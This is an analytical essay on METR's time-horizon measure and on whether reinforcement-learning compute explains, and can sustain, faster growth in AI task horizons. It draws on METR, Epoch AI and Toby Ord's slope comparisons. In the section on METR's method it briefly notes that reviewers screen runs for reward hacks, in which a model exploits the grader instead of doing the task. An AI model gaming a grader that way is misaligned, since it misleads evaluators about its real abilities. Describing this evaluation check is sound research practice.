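# Whether reinforcement-learning compute scaling can sustain the growth of AI task horizons

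## Time horizons, reinforcement learning and the two kinds of compute

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Length is measured by the time a skilled person needs for the same task. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025, mainly for software tasks. Researchers can use it to compare GPT-2, a 2019 model with a horizon of about two seconds, with recent models that can finish a day's programming.

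From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon on that chart doubled about every seven months. Growth has since sped up, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The speed-up coincided with developers starting to rely heavily on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Researchers disagree about whether RL caused the faster growth and whether more RL can keep it going.

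### How METR builds a time horizon

METR starts from a collection of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One of the longer tasks, at eight hours, is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster by writing custom code for graphics processors.

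Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of these tasks, with bonuses for finishing and for speed. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n times). One very slow person distorts this mean less than an ordinary average. If a task had no successful human time, researchers estimated one.

METR then connects each model to a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands on a computer and returns the output, and runs it several times on every task. The original study used about eight runs per task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure, which uses six. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. A program scores the result, and METR converts the score into a pass or a fail, using a threshold of roughly human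 performance. Reviewers also look for reward hacks, runs in which the model got its score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task.

METR now has a human time for every task and a success rate for every model on it. For each model it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 on very short tasks to near 0 on very long ones:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

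Here *p* is the predicted chance of success and *t* is the human time for the task. The parameters *h* and *β* are fitted separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how fast *p* falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

For a model with *h* at 120 minutes and *β* at 0.86, the curve predicts a success rate of about 64% on one-hour tasks and 36% on four-hour tasks, and it crosses 80% at 24 minutes. The 80% horizon is therefore five times shorter than the 50% horizon, within the typical range of four to six times that Kwa and colleagues found.

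Because the fitted curve has only two adjustable parameters, better results on short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. In a March post on modelling choices, METR (2026) took the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled. With no failures on those easy tasks to fit, the curve could drop more steeply, which brought the two horizons closer together.

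### What the number means

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can run by itself, though people often misread it that way. A model with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in far less than eight hours. METR reports that agents (models set up to act through tools) are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A large quantity of work also doesn't make a task long. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. The typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

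Time horizons are measured against people who are competent but new to the project. On a small set of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and AI agents' performance fitted task lengths based on the contractors' times. An eight-hour horizon therefore corresponds to much less than a day of an experienced maintainer's work.

Time-horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. METR (2026), in a January note by Thomas Kwa on the limits of the measure, cites an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Long horizons are especially hard to measure because long tasks are expensive to build and to time. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, also in January, 31 of them were eight hours or longer, and it had timed humans on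 only five of those. By May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Errors in METR's human times affect the growth rate less than the horizons themselves. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. An error that grew with task length would be a bigger problem for the growth rate. According to Kwa's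 note, if METR has misjudged the length of the long tasks, most of which are estimated, it could also be misjudging the acceleration in 2025.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and reasoning models

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and historically the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Each wrong prediction leads to a small correction to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge and fluent language, but it does not directly reward completing tasks.

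RL does reward that, provided something can supply the score. For mathematics and code, a program can supply it, and researchers call this a verifiable reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a mathematics grader that extracts the final answer from a marked box and compares it with the known answer, using algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions. Graders usually check code by running it against tests.

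Suppose the training task is to fix a small program that misreads dates. In a simplified step of RL, the model writes 16 attempts, the number DeepSeek used per question for its experimental model R1-Zero, according to lecture slides from Stanford (2026). The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. A program then runs tests on each attempt. Say four pass and score 1, while twelve fail and score 0. The average is 0.25, so each passing attempt is 0.75 above average and each failing one is 0.25 below. The training algorithm (in DeepSeek's case, group relative policy optimization, or GRPO) rescales these differences and adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of passing attempts slightly more likely and those of failing attempts slightly less likely. A full training run repeats this cycle a great many times on different tasks.

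Nobody has to show the model how to repair the program, but the score comes only at the end and covers the whole attempt, including both good and bad steps. If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average, so every difference is zero and the developer has paid for 16 attempts from which the model learns nothing. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this as a critical difficulty with hard problems and notes that one published method discards questions on which no attempt succeeds. RL of this kind therefore depends on pretraining to produce a model that already succeeds occasionally.

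Large-scale use of the method became public on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a model that was trained by RL to write out a long chain of thought before answering, and that learned in the process to catch its own mistakes and change approach when one failed. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model, solved 12%. "Reasoning model" became the usual name for systems of this type.

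OpenAI did not publish the details. DeepSeek published a recipe four months later, and an updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) summarises it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL directly after pretraining, rewarding only correct answers, working code and the right format. The Stanford slides show that the model's accuracy and response length rose together during training.

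METR's tasks have clear success criteria that a program can check, which also makes them usable for RL training. According to Kwa's note, anything a program can grade can become a training environment, so a benchmark has to be more realistic than the developers' own environments to avoid overstating the models' abilities. Such a benchmark is hard to build. RL could therefore lengthen measured horizons by more than it improves work that no program can grade.

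### Compute paid once and compute paid at every use

"Compute" means the amount of calculation a job uses and, in practice, the chips and electricity needed for it. A developer uses RL compute once per model, during the RL stage, which includes generating the model's attempts. A trained model uses inference compute every time it performs a task.

The cost of a longer horizon depends on which kind of compute produces it. If an RL run costs $100 million and the resulting model performs a billion tasks, training adds ten cents to each task, and less if more people use the model. If the model also generates $2 worth of tokens per task, that cost stays the same however many users it has. RL can also raise the cost per task, because a model trained to think at length generates more tokens each time someone uses it.

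More inference compute can also improve performance without further training. When OpenAI sampled 64 answers from o1 to each AIME problem and took the most common one, the score rose from 74% to 83%. With 1,000 samples ranked by a learned scoring function, it reached 93%. Task horizons can likewise grow through better training or a larger token budget for each task, and the chart of horizons against release dates does not separate the two.

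### Logarithmic axes and doubling times

OpenAI's announcement included two charts of o1's accuracy, one against RL compute and one against the compute used to answer. Accuracy rose smoothly in both. Both compute axes were logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplied compute by the same factor.

A straight line on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis means that each equal gain requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If a score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, the first 10 points take 9 extra units, going from 1 unit to 10. The next 10 points take 90 extra units, and the 10 after that take 900. Progress at a constant pace therefore requires exponentially growing compute, unless algorithmic progress (better methods or data, which yield the same capability from less compute) makes up the difference.

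No fixed rule converts an exam score into a time horizon, though. Horizons grow by multiples, so much of the argument about RL depends on how large a multiple of compute is needed to double them. If each doubling took ten times the RL compute, and nothing else helped, then a doubling every 3.6 months would require RL compute to grow about 2,000-fold a year, which no developer could keep up for long. If each doubling took only twice the compute, tenfold growth a year would be enough.

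If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. That factor is about 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months and about 10 for 3.6 months. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, counts a working day as 8 hours and a working year as 2,000. Going from a one-day horizon to a one-year horizon takes about eight doublings, or about four years and eight months at the slower rate and two years and five months at the faster.

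A forecast that assumes the wrong growth rate can prove wrong within months. In January 2026, when the best horizon was about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the best horizon at the end of the year. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra guessed 24 to allow for a possible speed-up. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast much too conservative.

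Doublings may not all be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons moved through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent speed-up could come from measuring progress in human task time.

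Three questions are in dispute. The first is what caused the growth of task horizons to speed up. RL arrived at about the right time, but other things were changing too, and the timing alone cannot show which was responsible. The second is what limits the trend: poor returns to RL compute, budgets that cannot keep multiplying, or the cost of running models on ever longer tasks. The third is how far ahead anyone can project the trend. The answers depend on one another. If RL spending is about to run out of room to grow, strong evidence that RL caused the speed-up would be a reason to expect a slowdown.

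## What the trend data show about the speed-up

There is good evidence that time horizons began to grow faster, but the size and date of the change are much less certain. METR's published doubling times for recent models range from about three months to more than five, mostly because the trend lines start at different points and METR used different sets of tasks.

### METR's estimates and the periods they cover

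In March 2025 METR fitted a single line to the logarithm of the longest horizon, using models from early 2019 up to that month, and found a doubling time of about seven months. This exponential trend fitted much better than a linear one or a hyperbolic one, which climbs towards infinity at a fixed date. The data available in early 2025 therefore suggested a constant doubling time. However, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about a later update, METR's original analysis also noted a possible faster doubling time of three to five months for 2024, based on six data points.

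*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to that point, compared with 210 days historically. By these estimates, most of the speed-up came in 2025. Only a few models set a new record in any one year, so a single release can change a yearly estimate substantially.

For Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the suite to 228. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, all released in 2023 or later. To cover the whole period, METR combined these with its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The resulting doubling times are below, with 95% intervals for the shorter windows where METR gave them.

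| Period of the fit | Old suite (170 tasks) | New suite (228 tasks) | Yearly growth on the new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to November 2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 to November 2025 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 to November 2025 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

All three periods end in November 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling time gets shorter down the table because the slow early years drop out, so 196, 131 and 89 days are not three successive measurements of an accelerating process. The recent pace barely affects the long fit because GPT-2 and GPT-3, at the start of the date range, have a lot of leverage over the slope of a single line. But METR noticed that the points followed the line slightly less closely than before, as they would if the true trend had a bend in it.

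The differences across each row come from the tasks. The doubling time since 2023 is a fifth shorter on the new suite, although the two fits cover largely the same models. The new trend is steeper because METR's estimates fell for the oldest of these models and rose for recent ones. The estimate for the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the one for the November 2023 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6. GPT-5's rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes.

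METR had also moved its tests to different software, but this mattered less. When it ran five models on the old tasks under both systems, some horizons rose and others fell, and three models tested on the new tasks scored almost the same under either system. METR attributes the steeper trend to the new tasks, which it says probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. METR also wrote in its January note on limitations that nobody has precisely defined the population of tasks the suite is supposed to sample. It therefore expects that different reasonable ways of extending the suite to much longer tasks could produce quite different trends.

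The estimated doubling time depends as much on the starting date as on the tasks. On the new suite, the two versions of GPT-4, released eight months apart, have practically the same horizon, and Claude Opus 4.5's is about six and a half doublings longer. That is one doubling every five months if counted from the first version's release in March 2023, but one every 3.8 months if counted from the second's in November 2023. The recent models are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes only from whether the trend line includes the eight months without measured progress.

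METR's figures changed again on 3 March 2026, when it corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values in the curve fit. The doubling times in the table predate this correction. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, and by early March the estimate was about 12 hours. Cotra gives this later estimate a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and explains that the interval is so wide because the model solved nearly all the tasks in the suite, leaving too few failures to locate its limit.

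The update of 20 November 2026 added harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. This falls between the January figures of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. It would be a mistake to conclude from either comparison that growth has slowed or sped up.

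Comparing individual horizons across task suites is just as risky. The rise from 12 hours in February to 27 hours in November cannot show a slowdown, because METR measured the two horizons on different tasks. The rise amounts to 1.2 doublings in nine months, or one about every eight months, which is similar to the old pace. But 27 hours is well inside the interval METR had already given for Claude Opus 4.6, and a revision of the suite in January changed GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% with no change in the model. The 3.6-month figure cannot rule out a very recent slowdown either, since a trend fitted over a long period responds late to a change at its end.

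### Epoch AI's test for a change of pace

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight candidate curves by how well each predicted AI models that had not yet been used to fit it. This is a better test for a speed-up than looking at a chart and picking the date where it seems to bend.

The researchers used four measures of capability. The first two were the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon on the January suite and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They built the other two themselves: a mathematics index from several sets of problems and an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks.

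The simplest candidate was a straight line through the logarithm of the horizon, which means a constant doubling time. Five others were smooth curves that bend upwards, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic lift to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The seventh was a line whose slope could change at a date chosen by the fitting procedure. The eighth was two unconnected straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models.

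A flexible curve can always be made to fit past data closely, so the researchers tested forecasts. For METR's horizons, they fitted all eight curves to the models available by January 2024 and measured how far each curve missed the models of the following six months. They then added one more model to the data and repeated the process until the data ran out, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. A curve that bends in the wrong place does badly on this test because its forecasts soon become inaccurate.

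The researchers also varied which models they included. One version kept only record-setters, and another kept only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two further versions used a value for every day, one of them to keep a burst of frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same in every version.

Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models performed best on METR's task horizons, the capabilities index and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. On a logarithmic scale, a slope two to three times as steep means a doubling time one-half to one-third as long. That would shorten the historical doubling time of seven months to between 2.3 and 3.5 months, close to METR's own estimates for the recent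 period.

The jump in level matters when extrapolating the trend because a one-off gain does not repeat. Suppose, for illustration, that the switch to reasoning models quadrupled horizons at once. That would account for two of the six and a half doublings between November 2023 and November 2025, and the remaining four and a half would have taken five and a half months each, not 3.8. Fitting a single line through the whole period includes the jump in the slope. Epoch AI separates the jump from the slope by fitting two lines, though each is fitted to fewer models.

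The test gives much stronger evidence that growth sped up than that it changed once and has been steady since. On any single measure, several of the upward-bending curves predicted about as well as the pair of lines. The researchers checked this by leaving out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the daily data, to see whether the ranking changed. They concluded that they could not pin down a precise growth rate. A single switch to a new constant pace and a pace that keeps rising look similar over two years, but they soon lead to very different forecasts. The three measures that agree are also not fully independent, because they cover many of the same models and concentrate on programming and mathematics.

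### Why the timing cannot identify the cause

Epoch AI's researchers sorted models by whether they reason, but they acknowledge that this label covers more than one change. Heavier use of RL, written reasoning and more inference compute all arrived within the same few months. They are also connected, since RL taught o1 to write a long chain of thought, which uses more inference compute. Reasoning models tend to have all three, while earlier models had much less of any of them. The two trend lines would therefore fit the data equally well whichever of the three caused most of the speed-up.

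METR's procedure does not separate the possible causes of the speed-up. After each evaluation, METR checks whether the model had a sufficient token budget. This is sensible for finding out what the model can do, but it lets inference compute vary from one model to the next. Isolating a cause requires changing one factor while holding the others constant, for instance by measuring a model's time horizon when it is not allowed to write out its reasoning.

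Some circumstantial evidence suggests that RL contributed to the speed-up. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the original result, describes agents as having more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. RL that scores a whole attempt trains agents to complete such sequences, and it came into heavy use at about the time this weakness began to shrink. The three measures that sped up also come from fields where a program can check the answer, which is where RL is easiest to apply.

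WeirdML V2 is the exception, with no sign of acceleration. A single straight line fitted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and have no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training has not focused on such constraints. If so, progress sped up only on the kinds of tasks that RL training focused on, as one would expect if RL caused the speed-up.

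I would not lean on this heavily, though.

Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a moderate change in slope. WeirdML's limit of five attempts also rules out one way of using more inference compute, repeatedly running and repairing code. The benchmark could therefore fail to show an acceleration driven by inference scaling as easily as one driven by RL.

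The trend data fit RL as a contributor to steadily faster growth better than as a source of sudden leaps. Before August 2025, there were reasonable arguments that a large increase in RL would bring horizons of about eight hours by that month, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. ryan_greenblatt concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps despite the much larger RL runs. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours, on METR's central estimate, about half a year after GPT-5.

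A more recent possible explanation for the speed-up is that AI now does part of the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly for this reason.

### Whether the measurement made the speed-up

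The way METR measures horizons could have produced the bend. The most specific reason to suspect this comes from Nguyen and Fithian's refit of METR's data, in which 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI models.

Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line between task difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a smooth curve whose slope can vary, and used the same spline for all 26 models. A fuller version also estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and accounted for similarities between related tasks and the tendency of repeated runs to agree. When a model attempted the same task several times, it either always passed or always failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

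To compare the methods, Nguyen and Fithian fitted each one to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Both spline versions scored better on average than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the methods gave nearly the same curve.

The range from 2 to 30 minutes is a factor of 15, or nearly four doublings, which would take 27 months at the historical pace. If difficulty hardly rises across the range, a model that can just manage the two-minute tasks needs only a little more ability to manage the thirty-minute ones, so its horizon should rise sharply. The best models crossed most of this range between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at 60 minutes on METR's January 2026 estimate. The suspected artefact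 therefore overlaps in time with the suspected speed-up.

Another result from the same analysis makes the artefact a much less likely explanation for METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model gives each AI an ability score based on the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and this score does not need converting into human time. After rescaling, the scores nearly match METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale (*R*² = 0.996). The typical gap between the two is about 6% of the spread between models. METR's straight-line fit uses results from the whole suite, so it largely averages over the flat stretch.

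One can infer from Nguyen and Fithian's result that a bend in METR's chart is also a bend in the ability scores, so the flat stretch can explain little of the bend. But the horizons inside the flat stretch are harder to take literally, because moving from 4 minutes to 15 made less difference to a model's chances on other tasks than the same multiple did elsewhere on the chart. The flat stretch may also explain why the GPT-4 estimates moved so much in January. Where tasks of 3 and 20 minutes are about equally hard, changing a few of them can shift the 50% point a long way. Those unstable estimates are the starting points for METR's trend since 2023.

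Growth after the flat stretch provides a separate check. The figures below are doubling times between pairs of models, calculated from METR's January estimates and, for GPT-2, its older estimate.

| Models | Change in horizon | Time between releases | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 2 seconds to 3.5 minutes | 49 months | 7.3 |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.5 to 60 minutes | 23 months | 5.7 |
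| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 to 320 minutes | 9 months | 3.7 |

Growth was fastest after the best models had passed the flat stretch. If the flat stretch had created the speed-up, growth should have slowed at that point. Each of the three rates depends on only two estimates, and the intervals are wide (32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5), so the order of the rates is more informative than their exact values.

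Errors in the human times could also explain the speed-up. A November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in each human time when estimating the horizons and the trend. This widened the confidence intervals on horizons by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its average, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

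If the correction were 28% for the oldest model and 47% for the newest, the difference would be only a fifth of a doubling, compared with six and a half doublings since 2023. A 10% error in the doubling time would turn seven months into 6.3 or 7.7, a change far too small to explain a fall to less than four.

An error that grows with task length could explain more of the speed-up. The horizon rose 5.3-fold in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, whereas at the old pace it would have risen 2.4-fold. For error to account for the whole difference, METR would have to have overstated the length of five-hour tasks, relative to one-hour tasks, by a factor of 2.2. Extending the comparison to Claude Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of 12 hours, raises the required error to a factor of almost four. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, so an error of 2.2 is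 conceivable, but an error of almost four would mean that it had seriously misjudged nearly every long task in the suite.

ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that would probably work in the opposite direction. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, their times would understate how long those tasks take everyone else. Correcting for this would lengthen the horizons of recent models most and make the estimated growth even faster.

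The best reason to think the speed-up is real is that the Epoch Capabilities Index and the mathematics index also accelerated. Neither uses the human task times that METR's method relies on, so a flaw specific to those times would not affect them. Curve fits cannot establish, however, whether equal steps on any of these scales represent equal amounts of underlying progress.

### The 50% and 80% trends

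A 50% horizon describes tasks that a model fails half the time, so it could grow quickly while dependable performance lagged behind. However, METR describes the growth trends at 50% and 80% success as very similar, although the 80% horizon is much shorter.

Comparisons between individual models are less consistent. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed METR's figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. OpenAI's earlier o3 had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes, so the 50% horizon had grown by half and the 80% horizon by a quarter. Claude Opus 4.6, released six months after GPT-5, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. Its 50% horizon was around ten times as long as its 80% horizon, compared with five and a half times for GPT-5. If this wider gap is real, the 80% horizon gained nearly one doubling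 less than the 50% horizon in those six months.

The difference between the 50% and 80% horizons' doubling times may not be real. The gap between the two horizons depends entirely on the slope of the fitted curve, and METR's March experiment showed that Claude Opus 4.6's slope was sensitive to a few failures on short tasks. If every model is given the same slope instead of its own, the ratio between the two horizons is the same for every model, so the two doubling times must be equal. Nguyen and Fithian found that this version predicted unseen results better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. That supports METR's description of the trends as similar, but it does not prove that the slopes are equal. With so few long tasks, a shared slope may predict better simply because it requires estimating fewer parameters.

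The present data can't be used to measure horizons at reliability levels above 80%. According to METR, measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, which is more than the whole January suite contains. Faulty tasks would also have to make up much less than 1% of the total. If 2% of tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble those at 50% and 80%, but it is extrapolating from those two levels.

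## What developers' published curves say about returns to RL

OpenAI published two charts for o1, one for RL compute and one for inference compute. Comparing them gives a rough idea of how much each kind of compute improves performance, which METR's trend line cannot show. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, makes this comparison in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025). He argues that RL has helped mainly by enabling models to benefit from long reasoning, and that further gains from RL compute alone will soon cost too much to pursue.

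There is fairly good evidence that the early gains came with much longer reasoning. The estimate of how much compute further gains will need is based on a few data points from two early models. Ord's estimate that an improvement the size of a new GPT generation would take a million times as much RL compute could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

### How much of the first gain came from longer reasoning

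Ord's first argument compares a reasoning model with the model its developer started from. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet suits this comparison because users can turn its thinking off or limit the length of that thinking. Ord assumed that Anthropic built it from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used scores and token counts that Epoch AI had collected for both models.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of tokens it writes. Ord extended this line back to the number of tokens the older model uses. The older model scores slightly below the line there, and the gap is the gain from RL at equal tokens. The rest of the improvement comes from longer reasoning.

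| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice olympiad qualifier) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longer reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens on the MATH problems and more than 10 times as many on GPQA Diamond.

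The 92% for OTIS Mock AIME is probably too high. Scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so the true curve must flatten near both ends. The older model's score was close to the bottom, where an extended straight line falls too low and makes the gain at equal tokens look too small. Ord found that an S-shaped curve narrows the difference, but that longer reasoning still accounts for most of the gain.

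Epoch AI had analysed the same two models in August 2025 and credited about half of the gain from reasoning to training and half to longer thinking. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* finds that an ordinary model would need around ten times as much pretraining compute to match a reasoning model's score, with individual estimates between 1 and 100 times. Epoch AI based the split on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which showed about half of this gain, on a logarithmic scale, with its thinking switched off.

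The two results differ mainly in how they treat the model with thinking off, which still writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Epoch AI attributes the benefit of those extra tokens to training, though it mentions the problem. Ord attributes it to longer reasoning, which is the better choice for finding out what a model can do with the same inference compute. Epoch AI also doubted whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet is just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. If Anthropic made other improvements too, some of the gain at equal tokens is not due to RL, which strengthens Ord's conclusion.

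The splits help separate one-off costs from costs per use, but neither measures how much of the improvement RL caused. The 45 points on OTIS Mock AIME required both the extra tokens and a model that could use them. Ord agrees that RL supplied that ability, so without RL most of those points would probably disappear too.

It also describes only the first step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model, when RL added perhaps 1% to the cost of training. The next tenfold increase in RL compute could have a different balance of effects. Ord used OpenAI's training curves to examine this.

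### Reading the slopes

In OpenAI's charts, 100 times more inference compute raised o1's accuracy on AIME from about 20% to about 80%. The same multiple of RL compute raised it from about 33% to about 66%. Both sets of points lie near a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so each chart gives a gain per order of magnitude, about 30 points for inference compute and 16.5 for RL compute. If multiplying RL compute by *r* gives the same gain as multiplying inference compute by *i*, then

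$$16.5\,\log_{10} r = 30\,\log_{10} i, \qquad \text{so} \qquad i = r^{0.55}$$

Ord rounds the exponent to one half, which makes *i* the square root of *r*. Increasing RL compute 10-fold then has the same effect as increasing inference compute about 3-fold, and a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute is equivalent to a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

At 16.5 points per order of magnitude, rising from 20% to 80% takes 3.6 orders of magnitude, or about 4,300 times the RL compute. Ord's rounded rule gives 10,000 times. An error of a point or two in reading a slope from a chart can therefore more than double the estimated increase in compute.

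Claude 3.7 Sonnet has about the same inference slope on a version of AIME, as do several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. Ord notes that for other combinations of model and benchmark, scores level off below 80% or improve more slowly.

The main check on the RL slope is a chart from the launch of o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model after o1. It shows o1's accuracy over three orders of magnitude of training compute and o3's over a fourth. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% across all four, or 15.5 points per order of magnitude, close to the earlier figure.

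OpenAI's presenters did not say which compute the horizontal axis measures. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* argues that it is almost certainly RL compute alone, because the first o1 point scored around 25% on a hard mathematics exam with 10,000 times less compute than the final o3. A model with that little total compute, including pretraining, would have had almost no chance of scoring that high.

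A bigger worry is that o3 may differ from o1 in more than RL compute. Epoch AI thinks o3 could have started from a newer base model, GPT-4.1. OpenAI (2025) also said o3 used an extra order of magnitude of both training compute and inference-time reasoning. If the models further along the chart reason for longer, then the gains it attributes to RL compute partly depend on inference compute. Ord's rule would then overstate the returns to RL for models compared at equal token counts.

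Longer answers could explain why the RL slope is only about half as steep. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the average answer grew fairly steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 training steps. If answer length rises in proportion to the number of steps, total compute rises with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. Accuracy that rose with the logarithm of steps would therefore rise half as fast with the logarithm of compute. This slope may not be fundamental, since a developer could improve it by controlling answer length. Ord links the poor returns to how little information each RL score carries, but a constant disadvantage of that kind would shift the line sideways without making it flatter.

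### Which RL multiples OpenAI disclosed

Ord also compared finished models at different token counts. On OpenAI's charts, o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of the tokens on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects. If each model had ten times the RL compute of the last, both results fit the rule that multiplying RL compute by ten improves scores as much as multiplying inference compute by three.

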